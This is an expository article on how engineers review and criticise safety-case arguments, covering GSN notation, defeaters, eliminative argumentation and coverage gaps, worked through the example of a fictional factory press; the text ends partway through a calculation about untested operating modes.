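# How safety arguments are criticised and defeated: coverage, dependence, directness and robustness

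## What a safety argument is and how it is reviewed

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies that build or run hazardous systems write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, and a regulator or customer reads them before deciding whether the system may go into service. The safety argument is the chain of claims within the case that links the evidence to the top claim, the conclusion everything else has to support. *Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, 2005) describes the purpose of a safety case as communicating a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" for the system's safety in a particular context. It notes that an argument has no foundation without evidence, and that readers given only evidence must work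 out for themselves whether and how it meets the safety objectives. Many engineers now prefer the wider term "assurance case", which also covers the same kind of argument about security or reliability.

The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, links its development to disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. After these disasters, operators were advised to argue explicitly that their systems were safe.

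The older alternative to a safety case is a rulebook. Investigators study an accident, an authority issues rules to prevent a repeat, and assurance consists of documenting that everyone followed them. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, grants that this works well for things like building codes. But rules drawn from past accidents are little help in anticipating new kinds of failure, which matters more as systems become less like their predecessors. Modern guidelines only partly solve this problem. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them, so developers who use a different method have trouble showing that it serves the same ends. A safety case states the rationale explicitly, so others can challenge it. DO-178C nevertheless had a very good record.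 As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements.

It is uncertain how much this improves safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found very little systematic research on the question, and the main study they cited drew only on published literature and interviews. Some safety cases are certainly bad. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. Hawkins sees the same faults elsewhere: authors look for evidence that favours a conclusion they have already reached, write the case after the design is finished, and treat it as paperwork.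 An author with those habits is unlikely to find the holes in the argument, so finding them depends largely on the reviewer.

### Claims, evidence, context and inference steps

Two notations for safety arguments are in common use. Engineers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the London consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE). Both present an argument as a diagram that runs from the top claim to the evidence.

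The current definition of GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company. A rectangle, called a "goal", contains a claim, which must be a statement that is either true or false, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures". A circle, called a "solution", contains a reference to an item of evidence. Between a claim and its sub-claims, the author may place a parallelogram, called a "strategy", which explains why the sub-claims support the claim. Other symbols show context (what the terms mean, which version of the system is covered, where it operates), justifications for a choice of words or strategy, and assumptions, which are statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by" and hollow-headed arrows mean "in the context of".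 Context and assumptions attached to a claim also apply to everything beneath it, and the arrows may not form a loop.

CAE has much the same parts as GSN. According to Rushby, the two differ visibly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, but the more substantial difference is that CAE users write longer justifications for each step, while GSN users rely more on the structure of the diagram. Rushby also complained that neither notation had a fully defined meaning and that people disagreed about how to read GSN's context symbol. This is a practical problem for reviewers, because two people can read the same diagram and disagree about what its author has committed to.

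An argument written in either notation can still be unsound. A GSN diagram records what somebody asserts, and SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that the assertion is true.

### The factory press

The GSN standard's running example is a simple argument about a fictional automated press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a factory called the "CCC Whatford Plant". The context for this claim is the design of the press, a description of its operation, and a description of the plant. The standard deliberately leaves "acceptably safe" undefined because the rest of the argument is supposed to show what it means.

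Two strategies support the top claim. The first argues over all identified operating hazards, with the list of those hazards attached as context, and it yields three sub-claims. Each states that the design sufficiently mitigates one hazard:

- the press plunger traps the operator's hands;
- the drive machinery traps the operator's hands;
- the drive machinery traps the operator's upper body.

The second strategy is to argue from compliance with all applicable safety standards and regulations. It too has three sub-claims, which cover the British regulations on work equipment, the British enactment of the European Machinery Directive, and IEC 61508. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety-related programmable electronics, and it applies to the press's control electronics.

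SCSC follows only one branch down to the evidence. Two further claims support the claim about hands in the drive machinery. The first is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. This rests on a claim that the design of the press provides adequate protection, which rests on an inspection report. The second is that the press will halt safely if somebody tampers with the cage. The example stops at this second claim, with a note that more explanation is required.

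### Why true premises do not settle the matter

Suppose every claim about the press is true, so the three hazards are under control and the press complies with all three sets of rules. Somebody could still be hurt, for instance by a burst hydraulic hose that nobody had listed as a hazard.

An argument is deductive if true premises guarantee its conclusion, and inductive if they only make it probable. Weaver and colleagues hold that a provably valid and sound safety argument cannot be achieved for most systems with the evidence usually available, and that GSN therefore has to allow inductive arguments. Rushby's explanation is that, to be certain a system will do no harm, an engineer would have to consider every circumstance it might meet and everything that could go wrong. There may be infinitely many of both, and engineers have limited time and money.

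Adding premises can make a step look deductive. If we add "the list of hazards is complete" and "control of every hazard on the list is what acceptably safe means" to the press argument, the top claim does follow. But nobody can be certain that the list is complete, so the doubt has only moved from the inference step into a premise. This still helps, because a reviewer can now see the doubt and ask about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make this part of their method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, where each inference step may carry a "sideclaim" stating the conditions under which the step is sound. They find that these conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt.

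Logic can test whether a step in a deductive argument is good. Inductive arguments have no equivalent test, and Rushby wrote in 2015 that there was no satisfactory or generally agreed method of assessing them. Specialists also disagree about where to look for one. GSN owes a great deal to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described arguments as data leading to a claim by way of a "warrant", with room for exceptions and for qualifiers such as "probably". Hawkins thinks that notations built on this foundation already have everything a compelling safety case needs. Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate, because Toulmin gave up the separation between an argument's form and its subject matter that allows logic to check the form on its own. The criteria that reviewers use in practice (coverage, dependence, directness, robustness and a few more) partly make up for the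 lack of a formal test by giving reviewers specific questions to ask about a step that cannot be proved.

### Single, linked and convergent support

The way sub-claims support the claim above them determines which of those questions matters most. Weaver and colleagues borrow three patterns of support from the philosopher Trudy Govier.

In single support, only one premise supports the parent claim. For example, only the inspection report supports the press-design claim, so if the report is wrong, the claim has no support.

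In linked support, several sub-claims each support a different part of the parent claim, and all of them are necessary. The three hazard claims work this way. Showing that the plunger cannot trap anyone's hands is no evidence that the drive machinery is safe, and if any one of the three claims fails, so does the argument that all identified hazards are under control.

Convergent support consists of two or more lines of support, called argument legs, that each independently address the whole parent claim. Weaver and colleagues give an example in an argument about the control logic of a press, although they do not call it convergent support. The parent claim is that once the press has passed the physical point of no return, it can close unintentionally only if a component fails. One item of evidence is a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures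 that could produce it. The other is a set of tests aimed at that hazard. Without the tests, the fault tree would still give some reason to believe the whole claim.

A reviewer should ask a different question about each kind of support. Single support relies on one step, so the main question is directness, such as whether the inspector looked at the press in the factory or only at the drawings. Linked support raises the question of coverage, because the parts have to add up to the whole and a missing part is easy to overlook. It also raises the question of robustness, because the step fails if any one premise fails. Convergent support still holds if one leg fails, but the extra confidence it offers depends on the legs not failing together, so the main concern is dependence. If the analyst and the tester both worked from the same mistaken description of the control system, two legs may be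 worth little more than one.

Yuan and Kelly (2011) make a similar division in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, which catalogues ten common forms of safety argument and lists the questions a critic should ask about each. For the argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with all identified hazards, the first question is how complete the list of hazards is. For the argument from diverse forms of evidence, the only question is whether the items are independent of one another. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction when they attach probabilities to arguments. They say that sub-claims may address different circumstances or the same circumstance in diverse ways, and that confidence in the parent claim may exceed confidence in the sub-claims only in the second case.

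Linked and convergent sub-claims look identical in GSN, with arrows running from the parent to each. The press's top claim, for example, has two strategies beneath it, one based on hazards and the other on compliance with standards. One reader may take compliance as a second, independent route to the conclusion that the press is safe. Another may take it as a necessary part of safety that the hazard list leaves out. If the press then breaches the work equipment regulations, the first reader still has the argument from hazards, but the second has no argument at all. SCSC supports the second reading, stating that where a claim has two strategies beneath it, both are required. Weaver and colleagues advise authors to keep each step purely linked or purely convergent, because readers of a mixed step cannot tell separate threads of argument from those that reinforce one another.

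### The staged review

The review procedure in the GSN standard comes from "Reviewing Assurance Arguments – A Step-by-Step Approach", a paper by Tim Kelly of the University of York for DSN 2007's *Workshop on Assurance Cases for Security* (2007), held in Edinburgh that June. The workshop's organisers wanted metrics for assurance cases, acknowledged that no commonly accepted approach existed, and put "What makes an argument compelling?" first on their list of questions. Kelly answered with a sequence of checks. Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) included them, as did SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) and the 2021 version, with very little change of wording.

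The first step in a review is to understand the argument by identifying its claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. This takes little effort with a well-made GSN diagram but can take a great deal with a long prose document, and reviewers complain of having to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument at all. For such cases, Origin Consulting (York) recommends using coloured highlighters, then trying to redraw the argument in GSN to test whether the reviewer has understood it.

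The reviewer next checks whether the argument is well-formed, which depends on its structure and not its content. The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, unsupported claims, evidence with no obvious role and disconnected fragments. Software can do some of this. In the press example, it would flag the unsupported claim that the press halts if somebody tampers with the cage.

The third step, expressive sufficiency, is to check whether the author has written down enough for a reader to follow the reasoning. SCSC gives an example that fails this check, a shortened version of the press argument in which the safety-cage claim sits directly under the top claim. A reader cannot see why a cage around the belts should make the press acceptably safe. The fix is to restore the missing intermediate claim about hands in the drive machinery.

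Only at the fourth step, argument criticism and defeat, does the reviewer ask whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough for the conclusion. The standard names six attributes on which the answer can depend:

- **Coverage:** how much of the conclusion the argument and evidence address. Evidence about some of the known hazards leaves a gap under a claim about all of them.
- **Dependence** (the standard has "dependency"): whether separate strands of argument are truly independent or share, for example, one flawed model of the system.
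- **Definition:** whether the limits placed on the claim or the evidence are too narrow or too loose. Nobody can approve a press for service on the strength of an argument that it is safe on Tuesdays.
- **Directness:** how directly the support addresses the conclusion. A record of good development practice is indirect evidence about the finished product.
- **Relevance:** whether the evidence bears on this conclusion at all. Test results from an earlier version of the software may not.
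- **Robustness:** how far the evidence could change before the conclusion fell. Meeting a target by a wide margin is better than just meeting it, other things being equal.

SCSC asks reviewers to name the attribute at fault, because an author can act on "lack of coverage" more easily than on "insufficient argument". The first version of the standard, in 2011, described indirect arguments as often unconvincing. The third version, in 2021, softened this to often unconvincing "in isolation", which leaves room for using them to support a more direct argument.

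The reviewer then audits the evidence, checking that each cited item exists and supports the claim made for it. This audit is unnumbered in the 2011 version and is step five in the 2021 version, although the accompanying diagram still shows four steps. If the press argument cites a hazard log to show that the engineers have closed every hazard, somebody has to open the log and check. The reviewer also asks how far to trust each item: how many mistakes it contains, who produced it, who reviewed it, and whether the tools used to produce it were fit for the purpose. Lastly, the reviewer looks for facts missing from the case that contradict a claim (a rebuttal) or break the link between a claim and its support (an undercutting).

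SCSC recommends reviewing the argument throughout development, with the eventual approver present if possible. Approvers are often unwilling to endorse an unfinished argument, so the aim at that stage is a "non-negative" response, meaning that they see no serious flaw so far. Hawkins goes further and recommends that authors stop and have the argument challenged each time they break a claim into sub-claims, before they build on the result. Yuan and Kelly point out that in practice there is often no one to challenge it.

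The steps are in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones and are harder. A reviewer has to find an argument before checking its structure, and the later steps need expert knowledge of the system, which is wasted on a document that fails for simpler reasons. Skipping ahead can also lead a reviewer to misdiagnose the problem. A reviewer who went straight to the fourth step with the cut-down press argument might object that a cage is poor evidence of safety and ask for more tests. But the author had a sound reason for citing the cage and failed to write it down, so the argument needs only one more sentence.

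The audit's place in the order of review is harder to defend. A reviewer can find out in a few minutes whether the inspection report exists, and if it does not, the branch of the argument above it fails however good the reasoning is. That check could sensibly come first. But to judge whether the report proves what it needs to prove, the reviewer must already know which claim depends on it, and how.

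## What it means to defeat a safety argument

A reviewer who finds a fault in a safety argument still has to work out how much of the argument it defeats. Suppose the claim that a factory press will not trap operators' hands in its drive machinery rests on the presence of a safety cage, which is supported by an inspection report. If the inspector looked at a different press, the report does not support the claim about the cage, although the cage may still be there. If the report is accurate but fitters remove the cage whenever they change a drive belt, the evidence is true but does not show that hands are safe. If the factory's accident book records a hand crushed in the belts last month, the claim itself is false.

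Criticism can show that a premise is false, that the support does not establish the conclusion, or that the conclusion is false. Engineers call a reason for any of these doubts a defeater. Only the accident book, which shows that the conclusion is false, means that somebody has to change the press. After either of the other discoveries, the press may still be safe, and a new inspection or a better argument may be enough.

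### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The idea came to safety engineering from philosophy, and to philosophy from law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that some conditions can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the agreement fits the standard definition of one. The philosopher John Pollock later divided defeaters into two kinds. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, begins with what he calls a prima facie reason, which creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, then:

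- R is a rebutting defeater if R is a reason for denying Q;
- R is an undercutting defeater if R is a reason for doubting that P would not be true unless Q were true.

For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Somebody then learns that red lamps are shining on it, and that red lamps can make things look red when they are not. This removes the reason for thinking the object is red, but is no evidence that it is white or blue.

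A defeater can itself be defeated. In Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (2008), somebody who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is not evidence about swans, and Herbert could still be right by accident, but Herbert's statement is no longer a reason to reject the conclusion, so the conclusion stands again. In simple cases like this, an inference is undefeated if everything it rests on is undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated, and otherwise it is defeated.

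These rules do not settle cases where two arguments rebut each other. If one reliable person reports rain and another, equally reliable, reports that it is dry, Pollock thinks the listener should believe neither. In a safety case, the author has to establish that the system is safe, so a tie counts against the author even if the critic has not established that the system is dangerous.

Pollock argues that rebutting and undercutting are enough to describe all defeat. A false premise needs no category of its own because it is usually the conclusion of an earlier inference. A critic can attack it there, and whatever rests on it loses its support. Engineers often prefer a separate name for this kind of defeat. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), call a doubt about the validity of evidence an "undermining" defeater. Their example is the argument that Tweety can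 fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion; if Tweety is a bat, that undermines the premise; and if Tweety is a juvenile of a species that flies, that undercuts the inference. Goodenough points out in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) that the presence of a hazard rebuts the claim that a system is safe.

The GSN standard uses Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting in its guidance for reviewers. Its example of rebuttal is the claim "Failure Mode X has never occurred", which a critic can answer by producing an incident report. In its example of undercutting, an argument concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. A critic then points out that the vehicle is on a private road. The premise is still true, but the conclusion no longer follows from it.

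SCSC's guidance on drawing challenges, however, defines these terms differently. There, a rebuttal is a counter-claim with its own supporting argument, undercutting means citing contrary facts or evidence directly, and either can attack any part of an argument. The incident report about Failure Mode X is therefore a rebuttal under the other section's definitions, but counts as undercutting under these if someone draws it as evidence directly against the claim. SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency in footnotes to both passages and promises to resolve it in the next version. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses "undercutting" in another sense, for any evidence that is inadequate to justify the confidence required, including simply having too few tests. Pollock's usage is the most helpful to an author because it separates doubts about the system from doubts about the argument.

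### A reply, and a defeater of the reply

Suppose we add some details to the standard's example of the press. The author argues from the inspection report that a cage encloses the motor, clutch and belts, and concludes that the press will not trap hands in the drive machinery. A critic objects that fitters take the cage off to change the belts, and that the belts can move while it is off. This objection undercuts the step from the cage enclosing the machinery to the conclusion that hands will not be trapped.

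The author replies that the cage has a switch that cuts the power when anybody opens it, and produces a test record. An engineer opened the cage and the motor lost power at once. If the belts cannot move while the cage is off, the critic's objection is false and the original claim stands again. (This reply would also help to support the standard's unfinished claim about tampering with the cage.)

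The critic then points out that the press has a heavy flywheel, which could keep the belts moving after the motor loses power, and that nobody timed how long the belts took to stop. The test record is accurate, but it does not show that the belts have stopped by the time a hand can reach them. This undercuts the reply, so the objection about the fitters stands again and the claim about hands is no longer supported.

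Nobody has yet shown that the press is dangerous. Suppose an engineer times the belts and finds that they run on for eight seconds, while a fitter can open the cage in two seconds. The point about the flywheel is now a rebuttal, and the author can't answer it by rewording the argument. The factory has to change the press, perhaps by adding a lock that holds the cage shut until the belts stop. The author can then answer the original objection differently, with a test of the lock as evidence.

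### How engineers record defeat

Version 3 of GSN introduced symbols for such disputes. A dashed "challenges" arrow runs from a claim or item of evidence to whatever it attacks, and a cross marks anything that has been defeated. The arrow can also point at a relationship between boxes, so the critic of the press can direct the flywheel objection at the link between the test record and the reply. SCSC warns that it is easy to attack valid evidence when the fault is in how it is used. Where several sub-claims jointly support a parent claim, GSN treats their support as one indivisible step. A critic of that step has to challenge the strategy that describes it, adding the strategy to the diagram if it is missing.

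How far a defeat spreads is a matter for expert judgement. SCSC describes a parent claim with three supporting claims, which might concern the product, the development process and experience in the field. If one of them is defeated, the parent claim survives with weaker support. That is reasonable for convergent support, but not for linked support such as the three hazard claims about the press. Both kinds of support look the same in GSN, so a reader cannot tell from the crosses alone how much damage a challenge has done. SCSC suggests that authors use the accompanying text to explain their judgement about how far a defeat spreads.

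Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). A critic may attach a defeater to any part of the argument, and it can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until somebody investigates the defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top claim. A sub-argument beneath the defeater records the investigation and either sustains or refutes the defeater. A reply can be another defeater, aimed at the first one or at part of its sub-argument, and that reply can have a defeater of its own.

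If the defeater turns out to be wrong, the main argument stands unchanged, although its authors can keep the exchange as commentary for later reviewers. If the defeater is right, they must change the argument and possibly the system, or openly accept the flaw as a tolerable risk.

A successful defeater normally leaves the claim it attacks unsupported rather than false. Bloomfield and colleagues give a logical reason for similar caution about false sub-claims. Concluding from "if A then B" and "A is false" that B is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, if there is no cage around the belts, hands may still be safe because the belts are out of reach.

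Bloomfield and colleagues use a newly installed electric light as their worked example. The bulb, switch and wiring all work, so the electrician claims that the light is OK. A critic objects that any of the three might soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection about the bulb, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the top claim stays unsupported. The objection also shows that the claim was ambiguous, because nobody had said how long the light must keep working to be OK. When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in May 2024, their software did not yet support reasoning with refuted claims.

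Eliminative argumentation builds a safety case around doubts from the start. Goodenough and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, took from Francis Bacon the principle that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. If engineers have identified n doubts and eliminated i of them, their confidence is written i|n, which is read "i out of n" and is not a fraction or a probability. A successful test adds to confidence only when somebody can say which doubt it removes.

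They apply this to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review of the design found no ambiguities, and logs of the device in use show no user errors. Against this evidence they set six doubts:

- the experts may have reviewed a design that is no longer current;
- their review process may have been deficient;
- the logs may be inaccurate;
- there may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity;
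- the users may have been atypical;
- the conditions of use may have been atypical.

They treat all but the last two as eliminated, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

Companies have used the method on real products, including BlackBerry QNX for the 2018 certification of its operating system. The company had prepared earlier cases with GSN and a probability model. It found that questioning the structure of the argument, as well as the evidence, "appears to ensure that the Assurance Case is more honest". This is one developer's impression, and the earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors.

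Engineers disagree about whether the people who approve a system should see these challenges and the answers to them. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Shankar's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But an evaluator with a doubt may want to know whether the developers considered it and how they answered it, so Bloomfield and colleagues' software can hide or show the defeaters. SCSC also leaves the choice to the author, and suggests keeping the challenges in a separate version or a side-argument if they clutter the diagram.

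### When no credible doubt remains

Answering objections one at a time does not settle when an argument is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby take their standard, indefeasibility, from the philosophical theory of knowledge. The people making the decision must be sure that they have dealt with every doubt they identified, and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Step by step, the reasoning for accepting a system on this standard is:

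1. A decision to accept a system is justified if the argument for it is sound and no credible new information would change that judgement.
2. Any information that would change the judgement would act as a defeater of some claim, item of evidence or inference step.
3. Developers and reviewers have searched thoroughly for defeaters.
4. They have refuted each one they found, changed the system or the argument to remove it, or examined it and accepted it as tolerable.
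5. So no credible doubt remains that would change the decision, and the decision is justified.

An auditor can check from the records how the team dealt with each known defeater. Any damaging discovery would also plausibly defeat some part of the argument, since a critic may attack any part of it, including the claim that nothing is missing. The search is the weak point because even a thorough one can miss something. The inference from "we looked hard" to "nothing credible remains" is therefore itself inductive. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

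The standard therefore depends heavily on the word "credible". Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts always remain, and say an argument can still be indefeasible if people know about these doubts and have made a conscious decision on each. They also say an argument isn't indefeasible if there may be doubts nobody knows about. Read literally, this would rule out every safety case ever written. A workable reading requires only that nobody has a good reason to expect another serious doubt, but then people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular case meets the standard.

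### Endless doubts and overlooked doubts

The search for defeaters has no natural end. Partly for this reason, SCSC regards looking for counter-evidence as one of the hardest parts of developing an argument. It is also hard because only someone who knows the field well will notice a missing fact. Goodenough and colleagues grant that engineers could in principle raise doubts forever, and that people new to the method find this disturbing. They reply that every safety case is already open to revision when new information appears, and that people always decide at some point that they have resolved enough doubts. Their method makes that decision visible, so others can question it.

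One rule is to stop searching for doubts when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt is credible and more argument would add no confidence. SCSC advises following a systematic process to its end and using expert judgement. Neither rule removes the conflict of interest, because the experts who judge that the search has gone far enough may also want the system approved.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose two ways to make the search less dependent on the author's goodwill. One is to have a different team write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job, because a single strong defeater is enough. The other way is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. They try this on a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the testers ignore failures along the way, so the report is weak evidence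 of reliability. The claim has to become "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", and the evidence has to support that.

Any inductive step is open to undercutting, because its premises could conceivably be true and its conclusion false. SCSC accepts this and tells reviewers to use judgement, so that they do not demand a deductive argument that nobody could supply. Pollock's definitions suggest how to apply that judgement, because they require a defeater to be a reason. For example, a sign at the gate saying that the road is private defeats the conclusion that the driver is speeding, but the mere possibility that the road is private does not.

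Assurance 2.0 is much stricter. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, any doubt leaves the top claim unsupported until somebody deals with it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when a missed hazard could kill someone and a reviewer may notice that something is wrong before being able to say what. But it also allows a careless or hostile reviewer to delay a good case with one sentence. A team using the method needs a quick way to dismiss unfounded doubts and record why.

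The objection to counting doubts is more serious. The keypad team scores 4|6, while a lazier team that lists only the four doubts it can answer scores 4|4, which the method defines as total confidence. If the keypad team thinks of a seventh doubt, its score drops to 4|7 although the keypad has not changed. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

Goodenough and colleagues reply that the total is "not so interesting" and that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Looking at those doubts helps a manager decide whether to pay for trials with more typical users, but it does not expose the lazy team, which has none left on its list. They give a better reply when they discuss a broader claim, that the team has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. They list as a separate doubt that the team may not have identified every relevant design error.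 A reviewer can then ask who searched for errors and how, though the count still doesn't measure how good the search was.

### Residual doubts

Teams often approve a system with some doubts unresolved. A residual doubt is one that nobody has refuted and that the people responsible have knowingly accepted. In GSN, it can stay in the finished diagram as a defeater. Assurance 2.0 requires a justification for accepting it, which must show that the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and impact. The defeater is then treated as false so the argument can count as complete. A reader who sees only that the argument is complete could therefore miss the doubt, and should also ask for the list of accepted risks.

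In SCSC's example of an insulin pump, the argument relies on the pump's design document, but a patient might alter the pump during use. SCSC accepts this doubt because patients in this group are generally responsible and there are no reports of tampering, and because the pump's own checks would very probably reveal any tampering. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a patient who had altered a pump might not mention it. The checks are a much better reason because engineers can test them.

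### Should every inference step be deductive?

Undercutting would be much less of a problem if every step were deductive. As Pollock observes, nobody can rationally deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without denying a premise. Suppose we add to the speeding argument the premises that the car is on a public road with a 70 mph limit and that no exemption applies to the driver. Learning that the road is private would then show that a premise is false, rather than undercut the inference.

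Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps in a safety argument to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", so that doubts have "nowhere to hide". An author who cannot yet close a gap can add an unsupported sideclaim that amounts to "something missing here" as a reminder. Steps that stay inductive need special attention, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the author should fill the gap or justify it as a residual risk.

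SCSC, by contrast, tells reviewers that assurance arguments are generally inductive. But the standard's formal definition of the notation sounds deductive, because placing sub-claims under a parent claim asserts that their truth is "sufficient to establish" the parent's.

Pollock thinks the old view that all good reasoning is deductive has been thoroughly discredited, because perception, generalisation from samples and everyday prediction justify conclusions without guaranteeing them. This does not refute Bloomfield and Rushby, who ask only that the premises be reasonable or plausible, and who leave the step from evidence to claim to human judgement. Both sides accept that the top claim is uncertain. They disagree about whether the author must state the uncertainty as a premise or may leave it in the step for a reviewer to find.

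*Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (Software Engineering Institute, 2015) places formal proof within an eliminative argument, where engineers still have to remove doubts about claims, evidence and inferences. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers with their ideas, but do not compare reviewers who worked from deductive arguments with reviewers who worked from inductive ones.

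The deductive form is most useful when the added premise is specific enough to investigate. An engineer can check "The belts stop before anyone can open the cage" by timing the press. Adding "No other exception applies" also makes a step deductive, but the engineer then has nothing specific to check, and an author can add it to every step in the case without having looked for any exceptions.

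## Coverage: whether the sub-claims add up to the top claim

The most common catch-all premise in safety arguments is that a list is complete. To test a claim's coverage, a reviewer assumes that every sub-claim beneath it is true and asks whether the claim could still be false. If it could, the reviewer should try to describe how, so that the author knows what is missing. For example, outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case named specific pathways to harm that it had left out.

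The factory press argument needs this test at two levels. The three hazard claims fully cover the list of identified operating hazards, because the author wrote one claim for each item. But the list omitted the burst hydraulic hose, so there is a gap one step above those claims, between "all identified hazards" and "all hazards". Limiting the list to "operating" hazards may leave another gap. A fitter who changes a drive belt is arguably not operating the press, so the list could leave out everything that might hurt the fitter.

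Coverage can also fail when no item is missing. In the GSN standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an example of a "divide and conquer" argument: a system is safe because sub-systems A, B and C are each safe. Suppose one sub-system of the press restarts the motor after a power cut, and another unlocks the cage during a power cut so that nobody gets trapped. Each design is reasonable on its own, but together they can start the belts with the cage open.

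Small risks can also add up. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), car makers tend to analyse hazards one at a time and mitigate each until none poses an unreasonable risk on its own. But fifty hazards that each cause an accident once in a million hours will together cause one about every 20,000 hours.

### The claim that nothing is missing

An author can make the gap explicit by adding a side-claim that the decomposition is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, require one wherever an argument divides a claim by hazard. It must state that the developers have identified all the hazards and that the argument considers them both individually and in combination. The mention of combinations would lead a reviewer to the power cut, but the argument would need a separate claim about total risk to cover fifty small risks adding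 up.

The GSN standard includes examples of two ways to record the claim that hazard identification is complete. In one, "All credible hazards have been identified" is an assumption. In the other, "All relevant hazards are identified" is a goal, which the author has to support. Using a goal is much better practice, because completeness is often the least certain premise in the argument and an assumption lets the author leave it unsupported.

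Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest forms this support could take in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, which the British defence laboratory Dstl commissioned. They judge a hazard analysis by what went into it (the risk criteria, the method and the people) and by whether it found all relevant scenarios, credible causes and potential controls. Their suggested evidence includes minutes of review meetings, simulation results, and reports of incidents and accidents.

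These kinds of evidence miss different hazards. In a Hazop, a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design, so somebody would have to ask what happens if the press's hydraulic pressure is too high. A model of every place where the press stores energy would also draw attention to the hoses. Neither is likely to reveal that a forklift truck could hit the press, because the truck is not part of the design. Accident reports from other factories might reveal it, since they record what has hurt people, but they contain little information about new features or accidents too rare to have happened yet.

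A traceability matrix links each known hazard to the safety requirements that deal with it. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that the developers have covered the hazards they listed but not whether they missed any.

Sometimes the author does not know enough about the subject to list all the sub-claims the argument needs. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument has four sub-claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. They suggest that specialists develop a theory of young men's driving, based on historical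 data and known risk factors, for the argument to cite. The specialists could still be wrong, but they are better able than the father to notice a missing topic.

### Scope, coverage and the ten operating modes

Menon, Hawkins and McDermid (2009) distinguish the scope of evidence, meaning what that kind of evidence could address, from its coverage, or what it did address.

Inspecting a stationary press can establish whether a guard is in place, but not how long the belts run after the motor loses power. The stopping time is outside the scope of the inspection, so somebody has to run the press and time it. A missing rear guard is within the scope, but if the inspector never walked round to the back, the inspection did not cover it. Another ten minutes of inspection would be enough to check there.

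Their example of incomplete coverage is a function with ten operating modes, of which the sub-claims address only seven. Some invented figures show how much the other three can matter. Suppose that tests show the function fails at most once in 10,000 demands in the seven tested modes, and that the three untested modes take up 2% of operating time. Suppose also that demands arrive evenly over time. Nobody has any evidence about the untested modes, so a worst-case bound must allow for failure on every demand there. The bound on the overall failure rate is:

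0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.020098

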